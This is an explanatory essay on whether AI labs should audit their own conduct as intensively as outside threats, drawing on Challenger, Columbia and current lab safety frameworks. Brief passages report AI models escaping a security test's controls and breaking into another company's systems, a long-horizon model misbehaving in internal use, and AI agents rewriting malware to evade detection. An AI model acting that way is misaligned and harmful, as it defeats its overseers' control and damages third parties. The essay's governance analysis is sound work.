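# Should AI labs scan their own internal practices as intensively as external threats?

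## What AI labs watch for, outside and inside

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, can look outward for danger, at what their models could help a criminal or hostile state do and at the people who already misuse them. They can also look inward, at whether staff still follow the safety rules, whether managers keep the company's published promises, and what happens to an engineer who raises a concern. In 2026 it became a pressing question whether the inward search deserves as much effort as the outward one. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that in February researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic, one of them citing ethical concerns, and that OpenAI dismantled the team responsible for ensuring that very advanced AI benefits everyone. In July the *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future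 of Life Institute, recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models came near agreed danger thresholds. That summer the public also learned that OpenAI's models had escaped the controls around an internal security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". When the programme arrived in November, a critic in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that only two of the four outside organisations seemed free to talk to employees.

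### Looking outward

Outward scanning is a lab's search for threats other than its own conduct, such as dangerous model capabilities, attackers and misuse by users. Model capabilities count as outside threats even though the model is on the lab's own servers, because the lab is examining its product rather than the behaviour of the people who make it.

Much of the work consists of capability evaluations, which test the most a model can do on tasks such as planning a cyberattack or troubleshooting work with a virus, often with some of its protections switched off. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' published policies by an independent research organisation, found that nine specify when or how often evaluations must happen, usually during training, before release and again afterwards.

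Such a test can change a product before anyone uses it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers tests of OpenAI's flagship model, which SecureBio got access to on 26 October 2026, 22 days before the model's public release. One test measures whether a model will help someone slip a dangerous sequence past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their orders. OpenAI has two defences against this, the model's own refusal and separate software, known as a classifier, that blocks the exchange. With the classifiers off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra declined 2.1 per cent of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had declined all of them. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that declined every request. The versions with full safeguards refused throughout, so ordinary users would not have met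 the gap directly. But a skilled user can sometimes trick a classifier, and a lab may switch one off for customers it trusts.

While evaluators study what a model might do for someone, threat-intelligence teams study what people are already doing with it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators find suspicious activity through detection tools, partners and public sources. They work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is, then ban the accounts and share what they learned with the colleagues who build the defences. For one analysis of hacking alone, Anthropic drew on 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026.

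Anthropic's latest threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September and covers seven kinds of harm, from influence campaigns to biological misuse. In one case, a group whose methods fit Russian state espionage used the company's Claude models to automate much of its hacking. Its targets included more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it went undetected. The report is good evidence that Anthropic looks for misuse, but weaker evidence of how much misuse exists, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical.

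Security monitoring protects the lab itself from thieves and intruders. For example, in the same report, Anthropic accuses Chinese labs, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models, an accusation that The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) highlights. The technique, called distillation, is to ask a rival's model a great many questions and train one's own model on the answers. Each question may look innocent, so the defender has to detect the theft from the pattern of use.

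### Looking inward

Inward scanning is a lab's search for risks in its own conduct, such as drifting norms, broken commitments, ignored warnings and unheard staff concerns. The methods used for it predate AI, and most are mundane.

In an invented case, a lab bars staff from using a new model inside the company until the safety team has finished testing it. Under deadline pressure, one team starts two days early, nothing bad happens, and by spring three teams are doing it. Several methods could reveal the problem. A yearly staff survey might show that fewer people now agree with the statement "this company would delay a launch for safety". An engineer could call an anonymous hotline. Someone could file a near-miss report, which records an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as the untested model wiping a copy of a customer database when only luck kept it away from the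 original. A compliance officer could compare test dates with dates of first use in the logs and find the breach. A tester who has resigned might raise concerns in an exit interview that seemed unwise to raise while a promotion was pending.

Every method in the example except the compliance check depends on people being willing to talk, and the staff of a lab with a serious problem may be the least willing. The compliance check instead needs a written rule and honest records.

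Internal audit oversees all of these. It is a unit inside a company that checks the company's controls and reports to the board, independently of the managers it checks. In the invented case, an auditor would ask why the compliance officer had missed the early starts for months and report the answer to the directors. Banks and listed companies have had such units for decades. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) sorted what an AI developer's auditors might examine into the model itself, the technical systems around it (access controls, logging, incident response), and governance, meaning who may approve a release and who may overrule them. Governance is the inward-looking part and has the least coverage, whereas auditing a model's behaviour is a form of outward scanning. Gomez and colleagues point out that tests on models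 largely cannot detect organisational failures, and they found little evidence, as of December 2025, that anyone was checking developers' governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

Surveys measure something different from what managers want to know, so some terms need defining. Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. There is no standard definition, but ARPANSA's *Safety culture*, guidance from Australia's radiation-protection agency, summarises it as "what people expect around here". For example, a restaurant cook might notice during a busy Friday dinner service that the chicken smells slightly off. Depending on the kitchen's safety culture, the cook might throw it out and the owner take the dish off the menu, or the cook might add more sauce because everybody there knows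 to do that.

Safety climate is what staff say in surveys about how seriously their organisation takes safety, and it is the usual measurable proxy for safety culture. The same cooks, for example, would rate the statement "my manager would back me if I threw food away" from one to five on an anonymous form. The Australian Department of Finance's *Element 3*, a guide to risk culture for public bodies, recommends, roughly, breaking the culture into attributes that a survey can measure, then using the first result as a benchmark for later ones. Safer Care Victoria's *Victorian Safety Culture Guide* (2025) urges hospital boards to track safety culture to catch early warning signs of harm. Both recommendations rely on survey answers reflecting what happens at work. But a cook may tick "four" for fear that the owner will recognise the handwriting, or because every previous kitchen was worse.

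A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger in their own organisation, either internally or to outsiders. A cook who tells the owner that the fridge has been warm for a week is a whistleblower, and so is one who is ignored and then calls the health inspector. People often use the word only for the second case, so it is easy to forget that if a lab's staff trusted its internal channel, most of what it could learn from whistleblowers would reach it privately.

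### Watching the models is not watching the organisation

AI labs use new models internally, sometimes long before releasing them to the public, and they monitor those models. This monitoring tracks what the models do, not whether the people in charge are skipping steps they should take, so it does not count as scanning the lab's own practices even though it happens inside the company.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model trained to work on hard problems for long stretches. The model misbehaved in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and restored limited access. These steps all concern the model, whereas an inquiry into the company's own practices would examine who had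 approved the access and on what evidence, whether anyone had objected, and how long it took anyone to read the first reports of odd behavior.

The Future of Life Institute scores AI companies on whistleblower protection under governance and accountability, and on how they monitor and control models internally under existential safety.

In practice, the two are harder to separate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a company's procedures, controls and norms for handling a model often matter as much to the risk as the model does. Its examples include whether a company's monitors cover every place where the model runs, and how the company responds when they flag something. A monitor is software, but whether staff keep it switched on during a busy week and read its alerts depends on the organisation. A lab can have excellent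 monitors and a poor record of acting on their alerts, which only an inquiry into its internal practices would reveal.

### Five ways to measure "as intensively"

"As intensively" is vague unless we specify what to measure. Five things can be measured: the money and staff devoted to scanning, how often it happens, how independent the reviewers are, how much power they have to stop work, and whether the findings are published. A lab can do well on one measure and badly on another. One familiar example is a well-funded ethics office that reports to the executive it is investigating.

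The obvious first comparison is of money and staff, counting computing power as money. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing that OpenAI uses to monitor models in development at about 20 per cent. A comparable figure for inward scanning would count auditors, compliance officers, the people who investigate hotline reports, and the hours that staff spend on surveys. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of models as expensive, since they need scarce specialists and constant repetition, and audits of governance as cheap. A lab could therefore examine itself very thoroughly for a small fraction of its evaluation budget, and comparing spending alone would make the inward effort look weaker than it is. A better test is whether the inward work has enough people.

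Frequency is easier to compare. Outward tests are timed to model releases, and Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a lab that audited its governance once a year would release about three major models between audits. As alternatives, they list half-yearly or quarterly audits, rapid reviews in response to events, and continuous auditing. They also judge that governance findings become outdated slowly, because lines of authority seldom change. That seems right for formal structure, but it is doubtful for working habits, since these can change in a single difficult quarter.

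Independence covers who picks the questions, who pays, and who decides which employees may speak. SecureBio took OpenAI's suggestions on how to draw out the model's full abilities but kept control of its own methods. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations in OpenAI's November programme, has less freedom. NPR reported that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Such limits matter little when testing whether a model knows virology, but they could make the result unreliable when assessors are trying to find out whether staff feel able to object.

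Scanning for risks is only commentary unless its findings can stop work. For external threats, that power exists at least on paper, since eight of the twelve policies that METR compared contain conditions for halting a model's development. It also exists to some degree in practice. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in 2026 while it tightened the security and monitoring of its research environments, according to a company statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. For internal practices, the equivalent would be a poor audit result, or a run of hotline reports, that delayed a launch. Who can overrule whom is an awkward question here, because the findings may concern the executives who would have to act on them. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end its leaders' ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it could not establish which body at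 Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without the executives' consent.

Outsiders can check labs' scanning most easily through what the labs publish. Anthropic issued threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released the same day as the model, has chapters on the model's biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities and on its use inside the company. To learn about inward scanning, outsiders mostly have to ask. The Future of Life Institute put sixteen questions about whistleblowing policies to nine companies, and four of them (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not respond to its survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Even a full answer would show only that a policy or hotline exists, not how many people called the hotline, how long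 they waited or what changed afterwards. Labs do have a good reason for caution about internal complaints that doesn't apply to reports on hackers, because in a team of six, a detailed account of a complaint gives away who made it. Yearly totals and outcomes for the whole company would carry much less of that risk.

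## Why organisations miss their own decline, and how to divide the effort

The case for inward scanning depends on the claim that many organisations decline slowly, over years, while the people inside believe all is well. If decline were quick and obvious, a lab would hardly need to search for it. Four researchers developed the best-known versions of this claim between the 1970s and the 1990s, mostly by studying accidents.

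### How trouble builds up unseen

Sociologist Barry Turner's *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976) compares the public inquiries into three disasters to examine what preceded them. In one, at Aberfan in Wales in 1966, a tip of colliery waste collapsed and killed 144 people, most of them children, after years of local complaints about the tip. Turner found that the institutions involved held rigid beliefs, neglected complaints from outsiders, and focused on "decoy" problems that seemed more pressing.

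Turner called the time before a disaster the incubation period, when events that contradict the accepted view of the hazard accumulate and people overlook them or explain them away. The teaching slides *A incubação dos desastres* give a definition of disaster that Turner later used with the psychologist Nick Pidgeon, which includes the collapse of precautions previously accepted as adequate. So an organisation that checks only whether staff take the agreed precautions can pass its own check until the disaster happens. One way to measure incubation is the detection lag, the time between a problem's first visible sign and the organisation recognising it.

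To explain the decline, Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes daily work as movement inside a space with three edges. The company goes broke beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and the work is unsafe beyond the third. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from the financial edge, and staff look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from the edge of overwork. Both pressures move it towards the unsafe edge. The invented lab whose teams started using a model two days early was drifting in this way, which doesn't require anyone to be reckless.

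Backup protection makes the drift harder to see. A plant with several safeguards keeps running normally when somebody disables one, so nobody notices that the safety margin has shrunk. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People in different departments and companies had separately made decisions that affected the ship's stability, its passenger numbers and the time pressure on its crew. Each was trying to do a normal job cheaply, and none could see how the decisions combined.

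Rasmussen doubted two common remedies. If engineers add a safety margin, people tend to use it up. Safety-culture campaigns can counter the pressure to save money, but only while they continue. He preferred to make the edge of safe operation visible to the people working near it and let them practise there. He also warned that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". That warning is the most direct argument in this literature for inward scanning, because managers need to see how close their staff are to the edge to keep them away from it.

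In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the British psychologist James Reason distinguished the mistakes that set off an accident from the weaknesses that were already there, which he called latent conditions. Suppose a hospital buys two drugs in nearly identical bottles. Nothing happens for six years, and then a tired nurse picks up the wrong one. The purchasing decision was the latent condition, and firing the nurse would not fix it. Reason pictured an organisation's defences as a row of slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. This suggests that an organisation can look for holes before anyone is hurt.

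### Challenger, from 1977 to 1986

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how people stop recognising warnings. In what she called the normalisation of deviance, people come to accept a departure from a safety rule because nothing bad followed the last time. Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) develops the idea from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

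Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. The designers did not expect hot gas to reach either ring. In 1977 a pressure test by the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, showed that the joint bent open, though the engineers had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. He drafted two further memos, which his branch chief signed and sent in 1978 and 1979. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated in 1986, found no reply to either memo.

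Marshall's managers took about five years, until 1982, to accept that the backup ring could stop working once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Three months later NASA approved a waiver so that the shuttle could keep flying. Several managers still believed that the backup ring would work in all but rare cases.

By then gas had already burned a ring on the second flight, in November 1981, and nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight. After two more rings burned on a flight in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and pointed to a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA kept flying on that margin of about 5 per cent, accepting up to a limit damage that the designers had not expected at all.

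In April 1985, gas eroded an O-ring in a nozzle joint by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and reached the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, put a formal constraint on future launches. He then waived it six times in a row before *Challenger*, and the officials two levels above him did not know it existed.

A safety check had made the damage more common. To test the seals, technicians pumped air into each joint, and the air could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. At lower pressures, only one of the first nine flights had shown a problem in the joints between segments. After NASA raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half did. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent as the pressure went up. Engineers knew about the holes but wanted the more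 reliable leak test that higher pressure gave them. Reason calls a sensible decision with a harmful side effect like this one a latent condition.

The paperwork then became misleading. In December 1985 Marshall asked for long-standing open problems to be closed. Thiokol's Brian Russell requested closure of the O-ring problem, although his team was still trying to fix it. When the commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, the tracking system recorded the problem as closed, which Mulloy later said was an error.

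On the evening of 27 January, forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning's launch. Cold rubber springs back slowly, and on the coldest flight so far, at 53°F, hot gas had leaked past the first rubber ring in four joints. Thiokol's engineers therefore recommended against launching below that temperature. They later described what followed to the Presidential Commission. A senior Marshall official, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation, and Thiokol's team asked for time to confer. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Then a senior vice president told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol reversed its advice. Lund said later that Thiokol normally had to prove a rocket was ready to fly, but that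 night had found itself trying to prove it was not.

The managers had also looked only at the flights with damaged rings, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. Nobody had added the undamaged flights to the comparison, which would have shown damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

The commission put much of the blame on communication, because the officials who gave final approval had not heard of the engineers' objections and would probably have stopped the launch if they had. Vaughan, by contrast, argues in *System Effects* that everyone at the agency knew about the burned rings but had come to regard the damage as tolerable after years of safe returns. Reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information, so each review passed the engineers' judgement upwards and added authority to it.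 Vaughan calls this structural secrecy because it hides how serious a problem is, even though nobody is deliberately concealing it.

Each account fits part of the record. NASA headquarters received a detailed briefing on the ring damage in August 1985, with the advice that it was safe to keep flying, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. But an eighteen-page analysis of the coldest flight had been cut to one page by the time it reached the top review in February 1985, and that page did not mention temperature.

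Vaughan's research suggests that compliance checks can miss drift. She had expected to find engineers and managers breaking rules. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as saying that the apparent violations turned out to be "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules". Even the waivers were formal. An auditor who compared the paperwork with the rulebook could have passed most of it. To catch the drift, the auditor would have needed to ask why the limit on acceptable damage kept moving.

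### Columbia, and the same pattern

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* and hit the shuttle's wing 81.9 seconds into the flight. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, and another seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a history much like the O-rings'. The design did not allow for foam strikes, yet NASA accepted the first ones and later classed new strikes as "in-family", meaning within past experience. The board compared that experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit each larger anomaly. Three months before *Columbia* flew, a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers gave the event a lower classification than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for a fix until after *Columbia*'s flight.

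The commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident asked NASA for a central safety office with its own money and direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office without the authority, and the safety teams at its centres still drew their funds from the activities they were checking. Budget cuts later reduced the number of people on those teams. When the Columbia Accident Investigation Board began work, NASA officials said that any employee could halt an operation at the first hint of trouble, but the board concluded that this picture "did not reflect reality".

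The failure to see the danger may also have deprived the crew of a chance of rescue. NASA staff spotted the foam strike on the second day of the flight, and some engineers were worried, but managers decided it posed no threat. NASA later calculated for the board that if managers had established the damage before the seventh day, another shuttle, *Atlantis*, might have reached the crew before their supplies ran out, provided launch preparations went perfectly.

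The *Columbia* board did not arrive at Vaughan's explanation independently, because she worked on its staff and wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. *Columbia* is therefore weaker confirmation of her theory than it first appears. But the facts about funding, postponed fixes and downgraded warnings do not depend on her theory, and they are similar enough in the two accidents to be worrying.

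### Objections and replies

The warnings about *Challenger* are easy to find in the files now that we know how it ended, but people at the time saw them among many other faults, because every shuttle flight had some and most were harmless. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, likened the launches to Russian roulette, and the *Columbia* board replied that the comparison is possible only in hindsight. Even the effect of cold looked uncertain the night before the launch, since gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Selection also skews the evidence, because researchers study organisations that let a standard slip and then had a disaster, and seldom those that let one slip without a disaster. Vaughan concedes that much less is known about cases where organisations restored a standard they had let slip.

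Dated documents partly answer this objection. Ray objected in 1977, Boisjoly warned in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order" six months before the launch, and NASA already had the figures needed for the missing temperature count. This reply is less convincing for *Columbia*, because the board found no comparable series of memos expressing worry about the foam. To answer the objection fully, somebody would have to run an inward search without knowing the outcome and record how often it raised a false alarm.

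A second complaint is that "culture" can explain any accident. People credited NASA's can-do attitude for its successes and then blamed it for its disasters, so it can't explain why one happened rather than the other. The idea was also hard to apply. Vaughan found that the Columbia board had been specific about changing NASA's structure but vague about changing its culture, which the agency's engineers thought "fuzzy". NASA advertised for a contractor to fix the culture, at first giving bidders three weeks to apply, and wanted data on cultural change within six months. Vaughan pointed out that this repeated the deadline pressure the board had criticised.

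The objection is right about culture as a label that people attach after an accident, but it has less force against specific claims that an inspector could check beforehand. The inspector could ask who pays the safety staff, whether they can run their own tests, and whether engineers stop when damage exceeds the predicted maximum or raise the maximum. An AI lab could ask whether it has ever loosened a danger threshold just as a model was approaching it. To find what such questions miss, Vaughan would bring in outside sociologists and anthropologists to watch the organisation at work, and replace them every year before they come to share its assumptions. She puts little faith in staff surveys, since insiders can be blind to their own habits.

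Charles Perrow, another American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will sometimes fail however careful their staff are. In his view, these systems are so complex that small failures combine in ways nobody can foresee, and so tightly coupled that the trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Extra safeguards may make things worse by adding complexity. Perrow thought the most dangerous of these technologies, including nuclear power, should be abandoned.

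Neither shuttle accident fits this description well, because in both cases one known fault had recurred for years, leaving plenty of time to act. Perrow's argument may apply better to large numbers of AI agents acting quickly on one another's output. A lab using such agents could examine itself honestly and still have an accident that no survey or audit would have predicted. That limits how much risk inward scanning can remove, but some accidents do give years of warning, and a lab cannot know in advance which kind it will have. Vaughan accepts part of Perrow's point, warning that reforms can add complexity and cause new mistakes.

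The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's pessimism on an organisation with an excellent reputation, the American military's command of its nuclear weapons. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) documents a series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong bell, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters, believing war had begun. An officer stopped them on the runway.

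Sagan argued that the military failed to learn from near misses because the people who would have had to report them were often the ones who would take the blame, and because secrecy kept lessons from spreading. From outside, a run of lucky escapes looked like a record of safety. If he is right, a lab that only asks its managers for bad news will hear little of it. But Sagan, an outsider with access to documents, did find the near misses, some three decades late. His research suggests that the same kind of search could work if it came sooner and the searchers did not answer to the people they were examining.

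### Dividing a budget: an illustration

A lab that accepts that its own conduct deserves some scrutiny still has to decide how to divide its money and staff time between that scrutiny and outside threats. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Let B be the whole scanning budget. The lab spends x on inward scanning and the rest, B − x, on outward scanning. P is the risk from its own conduct if it does no inward scanning, and Q is the risk from outside threats if it does no outward scanning. The numbers a and b measure how well each kind of scanning works. The risk that remains is

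P·exp(−a·x) + Q·exp(−b·(B − x)).

With the exponential form, each extra unit of spending removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, about 26 per cent at a = 0.3 and about 10 per cent at a = 0.1. Returns therefore diminish, as they probably do in real life, where the first audit finds more than the fifth.

The lab has found the best split when one more unit of money would remove equal amounts of risk on either side, which happens when a·P·exp(−a·x) = b·Q·exp(−b·(B − x)). Taking logarithms and solving for x gives

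x = [b·B + ln(aP/(bQ))]/(a + b).

The lab should spend nothing on inward scanning if the formula gives a negative number, and the whole budget if it gives more than B.

| Inward effectiveness a | Outward effectiveness b | P compared with Q | Budget B | Best inward spending x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | equal | 10 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | P is double | 10 | 6.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | equal | 10 | 4.10 |
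| 0.1 | 0.3 | equal | 10 | 4.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | equal | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | equal | 20 | 12.25 |

An equal split is best when the two risks are the same size and the two kinds of scanning work equally well. Otherwise, it is best only if the differences happen to cancel out. For example, if the risks are equal, a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, an equal split is best only when the budget is about 11.

Cutting the effectiveness of inward scanning to a third barely changes its best share of a budget of 10, because more risk remains and is still worth reducing. Doubling its effectiveness lowers the best inward spending to 4.10, because reducing the risk takes less money. So a lab with cheap, effective governance audits may be right to spend less on inward than on outward scanning.

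The best split depends heavily on the size of the budget. With the weaker inward tool, a lab with a budget of 3 should spend all of it on outside threats, because the first unit spent there removes far more risk than the first unit spent on inward scanning. Once the budget passes about 3.7, three quarters of every additional unit should go to inward scanning. A small startup could therefore be right to do no inward scanning, even though a rich lab with the same tools and risks should do some. The result is less reliable for very large budgets, because the model assumes that a weak tool keeps working however much a lab spends on it. In practice, repeating a staff survey will not help if employees are afraid to answer honestly.

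Finding the exact best split matters less than avoiding an extreme one. If P and Q are both 1, the budget is 10 and the lab uses the weaker inward tool, the best split leaves a total risk of 0.829, an equal split leaves 0.830, and spending everything on outside threats leaves 1.05. This tolerance for error is useful because nobody has measured a or P for an AI lab. Research on safety climate in other industries gives some idea of how well one inward tool works.

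### Detection multiplied by response

A lab averts a threat only if somebody detects it and somebody then acts, so the chance of averting it is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of action after detection. The model leaves out this important connection between the two kinds of scanning, because it is built on the assumption that the lab acts on whatever its outward scanning finds.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab's evaluators detect 90 per cent of dangerous capabilities, and that managers respond properly to half of what the evaluators report. The lab then averts 45 per cent of the threats (0.9 × 0.5). Improving detection to 95 per cent would raise that figure only to 47.5 per cent, and even perfect detection would raise it only to 50 per cent. Improving the response rate from 50 to 60 per cent, with detection still at 90 per cent, would raise it to 54 per cent.

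Thiokol's engineers had correctly identified the O-rings as the danger the night before *Challenger* flew. A better test of the rings might have made a difference only if it was strong enough to overcome the managers' reluctance to delay. In an AI lab, too, the response to a warning depends on whether someone reads the evaluators' report in time, whether that person can delay a release, and what happened to the last person who tried. Inward scanning examines these questions. A lab that answers them well gets more out of the evaluations it already pays for, a benefit the budget model does not count.

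The example does not prove that a lab should always work on its response first. Raising the response rate by ten points might be much harder than raising the detection rate by five, especially if it requires a chief executive to give up the power to overrule the safety team. And a lab that already acts on 95 per cent of its findings but detects only half of the threats should improve its tests.

The same multiplication also applies to inward scanning. Boisjoly knew that his managers were not listening, but knowing it did not help him. If an auditor discovers that executives routinely overrule the testers and reports this to those same executives, the chance of a proper response may be well below one half.

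## What labs promise and what the law requires

Whether executives must act on bad news about their own company depends partly on the company's written promises and partly on the law. The main written promise is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Most of the text in these frameworks covers what models can do. But METR lists accountability among their common elements, meaning some form of internal and external oversight to check that staff carry out the policy, and labs can build on this to scan their own practices.

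### Anthropic and OpenAI on the five measures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI has two overlapping documents. The *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, contains its own rules for dangerous capabilities, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how it meets Californian and European law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The existing version was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI, in *Path to Astra*, rated a model "Critical" for hacking ability for the first time.

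| Measure | Anthropic, outward | Anthropic, inward | OpenAI, outward | OpenAI, inward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and staff | In-house experts assess risks; no budget given | One officer oversees the policy and its resources | Evaluation and incident-response teams; no budget given | Legal and compliance staff; no budget given |
| Frequency | Risk report every 3–6 months, plus extra analyses of much stronger models | Outside review of procedures about once a year; quarterly update to the board on staff reports | Tests before release; a decision every 6 months on whether to update the model report | Assessment of the framework at least every 12 months |
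| Independence | Outside review in certain cases only | Outside reviewer checks procedures; staff can choose who receives a report | Outside experts at OpenAI's discretion | The company's own lawyers and compliance staff |
| Power to stop work | Chief executive and policy officer decide; board approval in some cases | "Corrective action" if a report proves true | No release if the remaining risk is too high; leaders can reject safety advice | Repair plan for breaches of the European code |
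| Publication | Risk reports, partly redacted | Changes to the policy; notice of serious breaches optional | System cards and summaries of tests | Material changes to the framework, within 30 days |

Outsiders struggle to establish even how labs staff their work on external threats. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

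The widest gap in the table is in the power to stop work. OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is too high. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. If their argument relies heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve it. Neither company requires a compliance review before a release or provides for a delay if staff complaints accumulate.

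Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review that covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that a risk report came out on time without judging whether its reasoning was sound.

Anthropic's risk reports come with a stronger requirement to examine the company's own practices. Each report must describe notable cases in which safety practices departed from those in the previous one. It must also revisit decisions made between reports to use powerful new models internally, in light of what the company has learned since. Comparing current practice with a description from a few months earlier is a sensible way to catch drift, and OpenAI's governance framework has no equivalent. The company's own experts write the reports, but at least 200 employees see the unredacted text and could challenge a false account.

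Anthropic also plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders", whether human or AI. The search might catch an engineer copying a model without permission. It seems less likely to flag executives who agree to shorten a test, because they have the authority to do so. The logging is one of Anthropic's public goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

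Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI similarly emphasized outward scanning in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework required a safety review before the company released a model that had reached one of its danger levels. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it could not reduce the model's worst risks. By July 2026, Google DeepMind and Meta had both weakened or voided their pledges to pause. In its August 2025 framework, xAI also promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches, with protection from retaliation. xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's latest survey, so outsiders have little idea whether anyone has used this channel.

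### How Anthropic handles reports of breaches

An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy can report this by name or anonymously, usually to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff must also be able to choose at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any problems it confirms, record its findings and protect the person who reported. Every quarter the directors receive an update on all such reports, including those the company could not substantiate. They also hear promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. The company may disclose such a breach to the public, but does not have to.

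The policy does not name an investigator. The officer's listed duties include both addressing reports of noncompliance and approving the development and release of models, so the person who handles a complaint about a release may be the one who approved it. An employee can avoid this by reporting to the other executive if they trust that executive more. The policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who shares the final decision on risk with the officer.

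The company keeps the detailed procedure in a separate document. In March 2026 it published an update that added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026, version history). The informal route could matter because someone who notices a team starting work with a model two days early may not want to file a formal accusation, but might ask whether the rule still applies.

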